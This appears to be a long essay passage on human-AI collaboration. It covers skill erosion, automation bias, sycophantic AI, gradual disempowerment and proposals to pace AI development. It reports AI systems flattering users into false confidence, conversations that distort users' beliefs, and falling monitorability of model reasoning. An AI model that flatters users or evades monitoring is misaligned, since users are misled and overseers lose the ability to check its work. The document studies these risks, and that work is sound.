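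*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found a similar loss among working programmers. In the study, 52 mostly junior engineers completed two tasks with Trio, a programming library none of them knew, and then took a quiz. Half could use an AI assistant for the tasks. According to Engineer's Codex, the AI group scored 17 per cent lower on the quiz, a difference of 4.15 points on a 27-point scale. The effect size was 0.74, so if scores follow a bell curve, the average engineer with AI did worse than about 77 per cent of those without it. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill people most need to check code written by AI. The median time on the tasks was 19.5 minutes with AI and 23 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

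How the engineers used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. InfoQ (2026) reports that those who asked it conceptual questions scored 65 per cent or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40 per cent. Engineers without AI also ran into more errors specific to Trio, and The Decoder notes that this apparently helped them understand how the library works. But Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned only access to the assistant. The engineers chose how to use it, and those curious enough to ask why the code works might have learned more anyway. The AI group also had only 26 people, so the comparison between styles of use is small.

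AI may affect effort as well as knowledge. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a set of randomised trials with 1,222 people, as summarised in CHATS-Lab's *Human–AI Coevolution*, a research index kept at Northeastern University. People did better while they had AI, but after losing it they gave up sooner and did worse. Someone who gives up sooner also gets less practice, which sustains the second loop.

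All of these researchers tested people without AI afterwards, which is the only way to find this kind of loss. School records are a poor substitute. Students score much higher on assignments with AI available than in supervised exams without it, but *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that assignments and exams also differ in format, timing and stakes.

Some loss of skill may be harmless, since people have always let skills go when a tool made them unnecessary. In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) accept that writing and calculation changed the mental work people do without making them worse at thinking. They worry more about generative AI because it also weighs the evidence and recommends what to do. A programmer can forget how to write Trio code without much harm if she never has to judge any. But in its account of Shen and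 Tamkin's trial, Anthropic says people will still need the skills to catch errors, guide the output and oversee AI in high-stakes work.

### What Go players learned from programs

Professional players of the board game Go are the best example of the first loop. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, and within a few years professionals could study with superhuman programs at home.

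In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong program to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chance of winning. The players' decisions had changed little in quality for decades, then improved clearly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had tried in that position before, and these moves were better than new moves had been in the past.

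Some of the improvement probably comes from memorising the openings a program plays most often. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found the largest gains early in the game, where memorised moves help most. But it also found that players made fewer errors and that their worst mistakes were less serious. Younger players gained more than older ones.

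These players have unusually good conditions for learning. Tournaments make them decide alone, so they have to keep practising. Afterwards they can compare each move with the one a much stronger program would choose, and they know who won. A researcher may wait months to learn whether her judgement was right, if she ever does. Although the players have improved, they aren't useful partners for the programs, which are still far stronger. Close work with AI can therefore improve a person's skill even when her help no longer improves the result.

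Teachers can try to create similar conditions. *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared how much 194 Harvard physics students learned from an AI tutor and from a good interactive class on the same material. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. The tutor's designers had told it to take students through one step at a time and had given it the correct solutions, so it did not have to work out the physics itself. The students took the test straight after the lesson, so the result doesn't show how much they remembered a year later.

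### Following a wrong suggestion

People who have kept their skills may still not use them when a machine disagrees with them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. Researchers measure it by deliberately giving people wrong suggestions.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment of this kind by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, and showed them ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten AI ratings were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

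| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were about equally accurate when the suggestions were correct, so a hospital that looked only at those cases could not have seen how much the groups differed when a suggestion was wrong. Even the very experienced readers lost almost half of their accuracy with wrong suggestions. However, the suggestions did not come from a real AI product, and 30 per cent of the later ones were wrong, so the results don't show how often this happens in a hospital.

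A newer mammography experiment, which CHATS-Lab also summarises, tested a possible remedy. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, with AI, and with AI that highlighted the parts of the image behind its answer. When the researchers had deliberately made the AI's answer wrong, automation bias occurred 36.1 per cent of the time without the highlighting and about 17 per cent with it. That is encouraging for designers who want systems to show their reasons, though six radiologists is a very small sample and 17 per cent is still a high rate.

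The least experienced readers were the easiest to mislead in both experiments, and also in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3 per cent of a set of scans as unremarkable on their own, but only 23.3 per cent after the AI had wrongly marked something on each scan. Very experienced readers rated 63.3 per cent as unremarkable both with and without the AI's marks. Today's experts learned to read scans mostly without AI, and successors who use it from the start may never gain the experience that protects against its errors.

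People can also judge a case correctly and still act on the machine's mistake. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes residents in breast imaging who received wrong estimates of cancer risk. In 19.4 per cent of the cases they had classified correctly, they still changed their recommendation for the patient to match the estimate. This is perhaps the most worrying number here for people's control of their work, because more training in reading images would not have fixed the problem.

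### When both partners drift

A person and an AI in a close feedback loop learn from each other, so a small bias can grow as it passes between them. *How Human–AI Feedback Loops Alter Human Perceptual, Emotional and Social Judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments on this effect with 1,401 people.

In one experiment, people glanced at a group of 12 faces and judged whether they looked more sad or more happy on average. The right answer was "sad" half the time, but people gave it about 53 per cent of the time. Glickman and Sharot trained an AI system on these answers, and it labelled the groups "sad" about 65 per cent of the time, because a learning system can score well on ambiguous data by favouring the more common label. Then new people did the task and saw the system's answer after giving their own. They began with almost no bias but were answering "sad" about 56 per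 cent of the time by the end, and they underestimated how much the system had influenced them.

The bias did not grow in this way when people worked with other people instead of the AI. An accurate AI system made people more accurate, so the loop does no harm if the information passing through it is correct. But people could not tell from the task itself whether their system was accurate or biased.

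A system that agrees too readily can also keep people from noticing that they are wrong. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) uses an old puzzle in which people try to discover a hidden rule about groups of three numbers, starting from the example 2, 4, 6. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" will grow more confident if she keeps seeing examples such as 8, 10, 12. But these also fit "any numbers going up", and she can find out that her rule is too narrow only by trying something like 1, 2, 9. Among 557 people, feedback from an ordinary language model made them less likely to discover the rule and inflated their confidence. People who saw examples chosen without regard to their guess found the rule five times as often.

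The speech researcher's afternoon went well because she learned from her AI system that training could not fully explain the odd results. A more agreeable system might have found her another laboratory with trained listeners and high scores. She would then have reached a wrong conclusion after just as many messages and with the same sense of progress.

### Who is steering

Feeling in control is therefore weak evidence of being in control. In 2023, readers of *Cyborgism* raised this problem against its claim that only the person steers in a person-and-model pair. One said the most fundamental objection to the plan was that nobody knows how to say whether a person keeps control over the combined system she has become part of. Another participant expected a loss of control to look less like a struggle for power than like new goals that neither the person nor the model had at the start.

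Suppose a writer uses Loom to choose one of five continuations, ten times in a row. If she only chooses, every idea in the text comes from the model, even though picking one of almost ten million possible texts (5<sup>10</sup>) may feel like a great deal of freedom. She can also type her own words, but after an hour of reading the model's, hers may be influenced by them. According to CHATS-Lab's summary of *Reactive Writers* (2026), which draws on 19 interviews and 1,291 writing sessions, people who write with AI shift from having ideas to evaluating the AI's suggestions and don't notice its influence.

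The authors conceded much of this in their reply. One agreed that the objection was important and said the whole point was to build systems in which the person stays fully in control, so finding a way to tell whether she does would be critical. janus added from experience that seeing several continuations at once weakens the model's influence, because each one looks arbitrary next to the others, but admitted that things that felt true still had an effect. Their main defence, that a base model has no aims of its own to impose, doesn't apply to the trained assistants most people now use.

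In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for loss of control in about 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. They used an AI classifier to find conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. For example, Claude might confirm a user's suspicion of a conspiracy, tell her that her partner is a bad person, or write a message to the partner that she sends unchanged. The potential for distortion was severe in about one conversation in 1,300 for beliefs, one in 2,100 for values, and one in 6,000 for actions.

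These rates are low, but if people held 100 million such conversations a day, the first rate would amount to about 77,000 of them. That figure doesn't show whether many small losses could add up to a loss of influence for society as a whole. The researchers usually couldn't see what people did afterwards, so they measured risk more than harm. Users rated the risky conversations more highly than others, so training models on user ratings could encourage such conversations. The potential for harm was also greatest in personal matters such as relationships. A researcher checking curves against data is better protected than someone asking whether to leave her husband, but the researcher is less protected when asking the system which question is worth studying.

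She also can't steer work she can't follow. Agents that show their steps help, as the highlighted mammograms suggest, but only if those steps produced the answer. OpenAI reported lower monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, its leading model in September 2026, meaning it is harder to detect what the model is doing, for instance by reading the reasoning it writes down. As monitorability falls, a person may carefully correct an explanation without examining what actually produced the answer.

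### What scientists want to keep

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) interviewed 17 scientists about what they would let agents do, and published the findings in *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* in November 2026. Many were glad to hand over work with large datasets, coding, documentation and repetitive administration, which would leave more time for fieldwork, mentoring and new ideas. They wanted scientists to help decide which tasks agents take on, how agents operate and how the results are judged. They also wanted to know which sources an agent had left out, which files it had opened, and who would answer for the findings.

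The researchers were divided about the future, with some excited by faster progress and others anxious about whether human scientists would have a role. One early-career biologist deliberately limited their AI use while learning skills they hoped to teach later. Another researcher doubted whether a correct result was enough if the person who produced it had learned nothing.

Seventeen volunteers from a network that Ai2 had already surveyed can't be taken to represent scientists in general, and Ai2 makes AI tools for scientists. Their answers still show a difficulty in dividing the work. Licklider wanted machines to take over the preparatory chores, and most of these scientists would agree. But Aiken and colleagues warn in Issues in Science and Technology (2026) that researchers who hand over literature review, data collection and analysis may lose the familiarity they need to form careful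 hypotheses and interpret results. The speech researcher recognised the odd points because she knew how that laboratory chose its listeners, and she probably learned that by reading papers an agent could have summarised for her.

Scientific taste may come from the same chores. Majumder, a speaker at a panel that Ai2 describes, defined taste as the judgement that separates an interesting result from one that is trivial, implausible or already understood, and said that current systems don't make those distinctions reliably. A scientist who still chooses the direction of research but gives up all the work that taught her to choose well may no longer have real control over it.

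### A loop that teaches

The evidence favours letting people try a task themselves first. A 2026 experiment in CHATS-Lab's index, with 393 people, varied when they could use a language model for a critical-thinking task. Access from the start helped those who were short of time but hurt those who had enough. People working in a close loop with AI can still write down their own answer first, as the researcher with the arithmetic problems did, though it will feel slow on a busy day.

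Hints and explanations also seem safer for a learner than finished answers, and the evidence from Go players suggests that she gains most if she later finds out who was right. In research, this means returning to old disagreements once the results are in, which few people do without a reminder. The system should offer evidence against her view as readily as evidence for it. Gutoreva and colleagues would also require AI systems to justify their claims, signal uncertainty and draw on varied sources. These proposals are sensible, but their paper doesn't test them.

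She should also do some of the work alone, both to stay in practice and to find out whether she is getting worse. She is unlikely to notice a decline by herself. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall like the one in Poland, from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, would require about 820 unaided examinations before the change and 820 after it. The Polish doctors averaged 34 each in the three months after the software arrived. A hospital can combine many doctors' records, or it can test each doctor on stored cases with known answers, which takes far fewer cases.

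Most of the studies were short. Shen and Tamkin's engineers used the assistant for about twenty minutes, the Turkish pupils used AI for four lessons, and Budzyń and colleagues followed doctors for three months after AI was introduced. The Norwegian trial ran for more than three years, though each doctor used AI for only part of that time. Only the Go studies cover several years of regular use, and they concern a game with a clear winner. None of these researchers followed the same people through years of close work with a general AI system, the arrangement that defenders of human-AI symbiosis propose.

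## Whether people can keep a real part once AI does better alone

A researcher can keep all her skill and still lose her part in the work if her AI system would do better without her. Licklider conceded this for the distant future. People in firms whose rivals may not wait for human decisions have reason to worry about it sooner.

### Why competition might remove people

*The Silent Consensus* is one of the clearest statements of this worry, although Dean Ball, who wrote it, hates the conclusion. Ball, a former White House adviser who is now head of strategic futures at OpenAI, published it on the company's site in November 2026 as his own view, not OpenAI's. He imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts, allocate capital and manufacture goods with almost no human labor, and do all of it better than human competitors, even those who use AI too. If human involvement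 only slows the company down, its owners and managers have a powerful incentive to hand control to the AI systems. If this happens throughout the economy, people give up control of commerce without anyone seizing it.

The argument has five premises:

1. AI systems will do nearly all of a firm's work, including its management, better alone than with people. *This is an empirical claim about technology.*
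2. Keeping people in the work then makes the firm perform worse. *This isn't empirical. It follows from what "better alone" means, if "better" includes speed and cost.*
3. Firms that perform better grow at the expense of the others. *This is an empirical claim about markets.*
4. Owners will give up control if keeping it costs them too much business. *This is an empirical claim about behaviour.*
5. No law, agreement or custom will stop enough of them. *This is empirical too, but people can still change whether it comes true.*

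Whether people should resist is a separate question of value.

The first premise is true of chess and of some decisions with a fixed set of answers, but not yet of a whole firm. Even at Anthropic, staff told METR that most of the speedup came from AI assisting people. As a firm's AI gets faster, though, human steps take up a larger share of the total time (Amdahl's law), so the firm has more reason to remove them. The premise could therefore become true one department at a time.

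The third premise takes effect faster when the advantage is larger. Suppose two competing firms start at the same size. One grows by 20 per cent a year, while the other, which waits for people to decide, grows by 15 per cent. After 20 years the slower firm still has about 30 per cent of their combined business. If the faster firm grows by 40 per cent a year instead, the slower firm's share falls to 2 per cent. Some customers will also pay for human involvement itself, as chess fans do when they watch people play even though a laptop could find better moves.

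Ball thinks those who expect people to lose control have overestimated the speed of the change. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he argued that if today's systems had been described to them five or ten years ago, they would probably have predicted far more joblessness than there is. This is a reason to distrust confident predictions of when people will lose control, but it doesn't show that they won't, because the systems firms have had so far still need people. Ball accepts that if autonomous companies start to beat human competitors, many basic principles of liberalism may have to go.

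### Institutions that no longer need people

Someone who loses her job to an autonomous firm is still a customer and a voter, so she might expect other institutions to protect her. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this protection depends partly on those institutions needing her. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, but also because economies and states can't run without human labor and thought. The second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

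A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for money, and she has money mostly because she works too. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP, and labor's share of GDP has stayed around 60 per cent for over a century. If AI does the work, money no longer goes mainly to workers, and firms have less reason to make what workers want.

Governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues think this need encouraged states to educate their citizens and give them political rights. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Ball argues similarly in *These Parchment Barriers* that political power has always rested on the cooperation of many people, and that a state with autonomous forces and an automated bureaucracy might no longer need that cooperation.

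The changes can also speed each other up. A company that gets rich by replacing people can spend some of that money to change laws and public opinion, making it easier to replace more people. This can happen without any AI system plotting against people, so making each system obey its owner wouldn't prevent it. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably on investments or government payments but have less and less say in what the economy does. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy, and they struggle to afford necessities.

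There is no direct evidence for any of this, since every economy so far has depended on people. Oil states offer a rough comparison. Several have given their citizens little say, but Norway has stayed a democracy with generous public services. It was already a democracy when it found oil, and it still needed its people's labor. This suggests that good institutions can survive when a state comes to depend somewhat less on its citizens, if the institutions come first. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one, points out that such accounts also assume uninterrupted AI progress. If progress stalled while firms still needed people for much of their work, the mechanism would be far weaker.

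### Two reasons for a human part

A surgeon operates because she is good at surgery. Her patient decides whether to have the operation because it is his body, even though she knows much more about it than he does. If a machine becomes the better surgeon, she loses her reason for operating, but his reason for deciding still applies.

People may have a part in some work because they do it better, or because the decision is theirs to make. In research, they have a part mostly because of their skill. A researcher has no right to fit a curve herself if a system fits it better, and the same is true of most of the activities that Weston and Foerster list, such as designing methods and running experiments. But when a public agency chooses between studying a rare childhood disease and a common disease of old age, the decision belongs to people however good an AI system may be at planning research,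 because the public funds the work and patients live with the choice. The right to decide applies to far fewer decisions than skill does, and it wouldn't justify thirty or forty exchanges in an afternoon about cleaning data.

The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* reports Ball's argument that people should stay in control because they built civilisation, so AI systems that join the conversation must accept that it is a human one. The Salient agrees with his conclusion but objects that without an account of virtue or value, he can't say what human control is for. The appeal to history is also weak, because nobody alive built most of civilisation, and AI systems may build much of what comes next. It seems better to say that people should decide because they have to live with the result, just as patients decide whether to have surgery they didn't invent.

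Would people keep control if giving it up made them richer? Ezra Klein asked this in a New York Times essay, which the Bulgarian site Taralezh published as *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*. Imagine that Americans can press a red button that makes China the dominant power for good. In return they get new medicines, cheap energy and long lives of luxury. Klein then puts AI in China's place. Someone who believes every promise and still refuses must value control for its own sake, or at least want to be able to change her mind later. (Many Americans would refuse because they distrust China's government, so the example proves less than it seems to.)

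The patient's right to decide means little if he doesn't know what he is agreeing to. He has to know what the operation will do to him, what could go wrong and what else he could choose, though not how to perform it. This is a second reason for close collaboration, because taking part in the work is one way to learn what is at stake. The speech researcher realized she was asking the wrong question when she looked at odd data points with her system. A good explanation might sometimes teach people as much in ten minutes, and then they could keep the decision without the collaboration.

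If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the patient's power to enforce his claim may depend on his being useful, even though the claim itself does not. People who are no longer needed may therefore find that nobody respects their claims.

### Someone who always says yes

Suppose an AI system sends the director of a medical charity a spending plan every month, and over ten years she approves all 120. The list of approvals doesn't show why she signed. She may have read each plan, understood that it put common diseases ahead of rare ones, and agreed. She may have signed because the plans had always turned out well. Or she may have disliked many of them but signed anyway, because donors would otherwise have left for a rival charity that followed its AI system's advice.

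If she read the plans and agreed with them, she had a real part, even though she never changed a word. She would have refused a plan that went against her aims, and a system designed to win her approval has to take that into account. A president who never vetoes a bill can influence legislation in the same way, because legislators know which bills the president would veto. If she signed out of habit, the charity would have spent its money the same way without her. If she signed for fear of losing donors, she understood the plans but had no real choice, so better explanations wouldn't help her.

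The planted mistakes described earlier test whether she is good at the work. To test whether she is making the decisions herself or signing out of habit, her colleagues should plant competent plans that serve somebody else's aims. One might save the most lives per dollar by abandoning the rare diseases that the charity exists to fight. If she spots all of 20 such plans, her colleagues can be about 95 per cent confident that she would miss fewer than 14 per cent of them. They would have to repeat the test, because ten years of agreeing may weaken her judgment.

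Even with a good score, a system that learns from her approvals may learn what gets her signature instead of what serves her aims. It may also have changed her aims over the years, as the biased system in Glickman and Sharot's experiment changed how people judged faces. She would then sincerely agree with plans she would once have refused. Comparing those plans with aims she wrote down at the start would reveal the change, but not whether she had been misled or had learned something.

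### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed limits on how intelligent AI systems may become relative to people. It argued that we might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond our understanding. The limits would rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold.

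OpenAI thinks the most promising yardstick is perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text:

perplexity = 1 / (the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next)

If a model gives the next three words in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their geometric mean is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. The model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and has published how its models' perplexity has changed over time, although that information is useful to competitors.

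This yardstick has practical problems. Developers would have to test their models on the same text, which none of the models had seen in training, and count words in the same way. A bigger problem is that a system can become more capable without getting better at predicting text, for instance by reasoning for longer, using better tools or working in a group of a thousand agents. That is presumably one reason OpenAI wants other evaluations too. The proposal also compares AI with people, and perplexity alone doesn't show how far a system exceeds them, so someone would have to work out which value corresponds to more than people can handle.

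OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on monitorability, because its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. This is a sensible safety test, but it wouldn't guarantee people a part in the work. The monitor can be another AI system, as it mostly is at Anthropic, so a model could pass even if no human understood what it was doing. To protect a human part, the test would have to show that the people responsible understood the system's proposals well enough to refuse a bad one.

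OpenAI says society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denies that people should surrender their free will to AI and wants legitimate democratic processes to govern it. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* replies that such a process would start by asking whether to build the technology at all. That objection also applies to OpenAI's position. If the people who have to live with the result should decide how far AI goes, it is hard to see why they shouldn't also decide whether to build it.

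### Slowing the pace

Amodei wants to slow development without stopping it. In a September 2026 essay, he argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for safety research. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists his steps: independent evaluators inside the companies, common standards among companies in democracies, and then an attempt at global coordination.

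Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, proposed five principles for legislation. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), one is a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The authorities could extend it. Anthropic is testing a 14-day version on its own models, which may still help with safety and security research during the wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei as wanting to make sure "humans stay in the loop of AI development", and reports that he compares the wait to a control rod in a reactor.

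The comparison is apt because the rule would matter most if development became very fast. If each model helps build the next, a 90-day wait allows at most about four generations a year, a 60-day wait allows six, and Anthropic's 14 days would allow 26. At present, the rule would only slightly affect a laboratory that produces one major new model every six months. If AI systems could design and train a successor in a week, a 90-day wait would slow the process more than tenfold.

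A delay gives people time but doesn't ensure that they use it. During the 90 days, researchers could study the new model closely, or they could just sign off automatic test reports. Zvi Mowshowitz, who otherwise supports much of the plan, doubts that its risk reports and audits would be effective. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he also writes that the companies aren't giving evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to hide intellectual property. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video start-up, criticizes Amodei for saying a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also says that the leading companies would end up writing the rules.

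### Leaving it to the market

Unger and Narayanan hope to change the direction of AI from the bottom up, through products that firms want to buy. For example, a start-up might build an agent whose reasoning lawyers can follow and correct. If law firms that used it did better work than firms that tried to automate everything, they would buy more of it. Developers would then have money to make the agent a better partner, and competition would favour keeping people in the work.

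This depends entirely on the partnership doing better than the AI system alone. Ball's imagined company beats even competitors that combine people with AI, and in that case the same market would push people out. The market can therefore make collaboration last longer, perhaps much longer where clients want to deal with a person, but it can't protect a role that no longer pays for itself. The extra time could still be very valuable, because a society in which many lawyers, doctors and scientists understand what their AI systems do is better prepared to decide on limits than one in which they stopped following the work years ago.

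### Laws that require a human decision

A law can require a human to make a decision whether or not AI would make a better one. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, to allow effective human oversight. Once the rule applies, an overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, guard against automation bias, override the output and stop the system. In 2026 California went further and banned employers from relying on AI alone to fire someone.

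These laws rest on a version of the second reason. A worker can't decide whether she is fired, but she can reasonably demand that a person make the decision and answer for it.

It is easier for a law to make a manager sign a decision than to make her use her own judgement. A manager who gets 240 recommendations for dismissal in an eight-hour day can spend two minutes on each, and she would probably approve nearly all of them. A stricter law could require her to hear the worker and write down her own reasons, and regulators could look for managers who never disagree with the system. Even this wouldn't always work, judging by the radiologists who deferred to CheXpert when it was uncertain. If the system is more accurate than she is, her review may also lead to more mistakes. A law can limit the harm by letting her block a dismissal but not order one the system didn't recommend. Her mistakes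 would then leave a few people in jobs they should have lost, which is usually easier to correct than an unfair dismissal.

Neither law does much to keep people in research. Article 14 covers uses that the EU lists as high-risk, and running experiments on language models isn't one of them. A laboratory could remove every human from its AI research without violating Article 14.

### Raising human ability

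Since OpenAI's limits are relative to people, they could rise if people became more capable. AI could go beyond the most advanced work that the responsible people can follow, but only by the gap that society permits. A developer that wanted a more powerful model would then have a reason to pay for better training for those people and clearer tools. OpenAI doesn't spell out its proposal this way, but the incentive would be useful. Ball also hopes that AI can expand people's abilities, and urged his Harvard audience to use it to question the world more boldly.

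One objection is that people learn slowly. A doctor trains for about a decade, while a developer can run as many copies of a trained AI system as its computers can handle. Kulveit and colleagues also expect firms and individuals to stop investing in skills that AI may soon take over, so human ability could fall even before AI replaces it. Go players improved after studying with superhuman programs, but the programs are still far ahead.

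But people can make their own decisions without keeping up with AI. The patient never knows as much as the surgeon, but to decide for himself he needs only an honest explanation of the choice, and preferably a second opinion from someone with no stake in the first. The charity's director could get a second opinion by asking a different developer's system to argue against each plan. This would help only if the two systems didn't share the same faults and she could follow the argument. It is uncertain how long people could follow such arguments as the plans became more complex, and here too, raising human ability may only delay the problem.

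### What one firm or country can do alone

A firm can train its staff and buy collaborative tools without asking anyone, and it may profit from both as long as people improve the work. It can also let in outside evaluators. In September, Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observed that outside evaluation was the only part of Amodei's plan that Anthropic had committed to on its own, and that real slowing always depended on others. Anthropic has since postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, so Infobae was slightly too pessimistic. The delay gives Anthropic's staff time to improve security and alignment, but it doesn't slow anyone else. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. OpenAI says its own September pause had "a real competitive cost", which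 it gives as a reason for wanting shared standards.

A country can act alone to require that humans make decisions about people who live there. An employer who fires a worker in California can't escape such a rule by making the decision in another country. Keeping human managers in firms that sell abroad is much harder for one country, because foreign rivals without human managers could undercut those firms. Keeping people in AI research is harder still, because a laboratory can do the research almost anywhere that has enough computers.

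The same is true of waiting periods. Amodei thinks American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 90-day wait delayed each new generation of American models by the full 90 days and China did nothing similar, two generations would use up a six-month lead and four would use up a 12-month lead. The real loss would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait. Amodei also wants to restrict exports of advanced chips to China, which might preserve more of the lead but would be unlikely to make China more willing to cooperate.

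Limits on AI itself therefore need agreement, first between companies and then between countries. Infobae notes that American companies would need an exemption from competition law even to discuss limits on their pace. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, and that China's *Global Times* called the idea an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Any agreement would also need to be checked. Measuring a secret model's perplexity requires access to the probabilities it assigns, which an evaluator inside the company could have but an outsider can't. If one firm lets evaluators in on its own, that may not slow anyone down, but it makes a later limit easier for others to trust.
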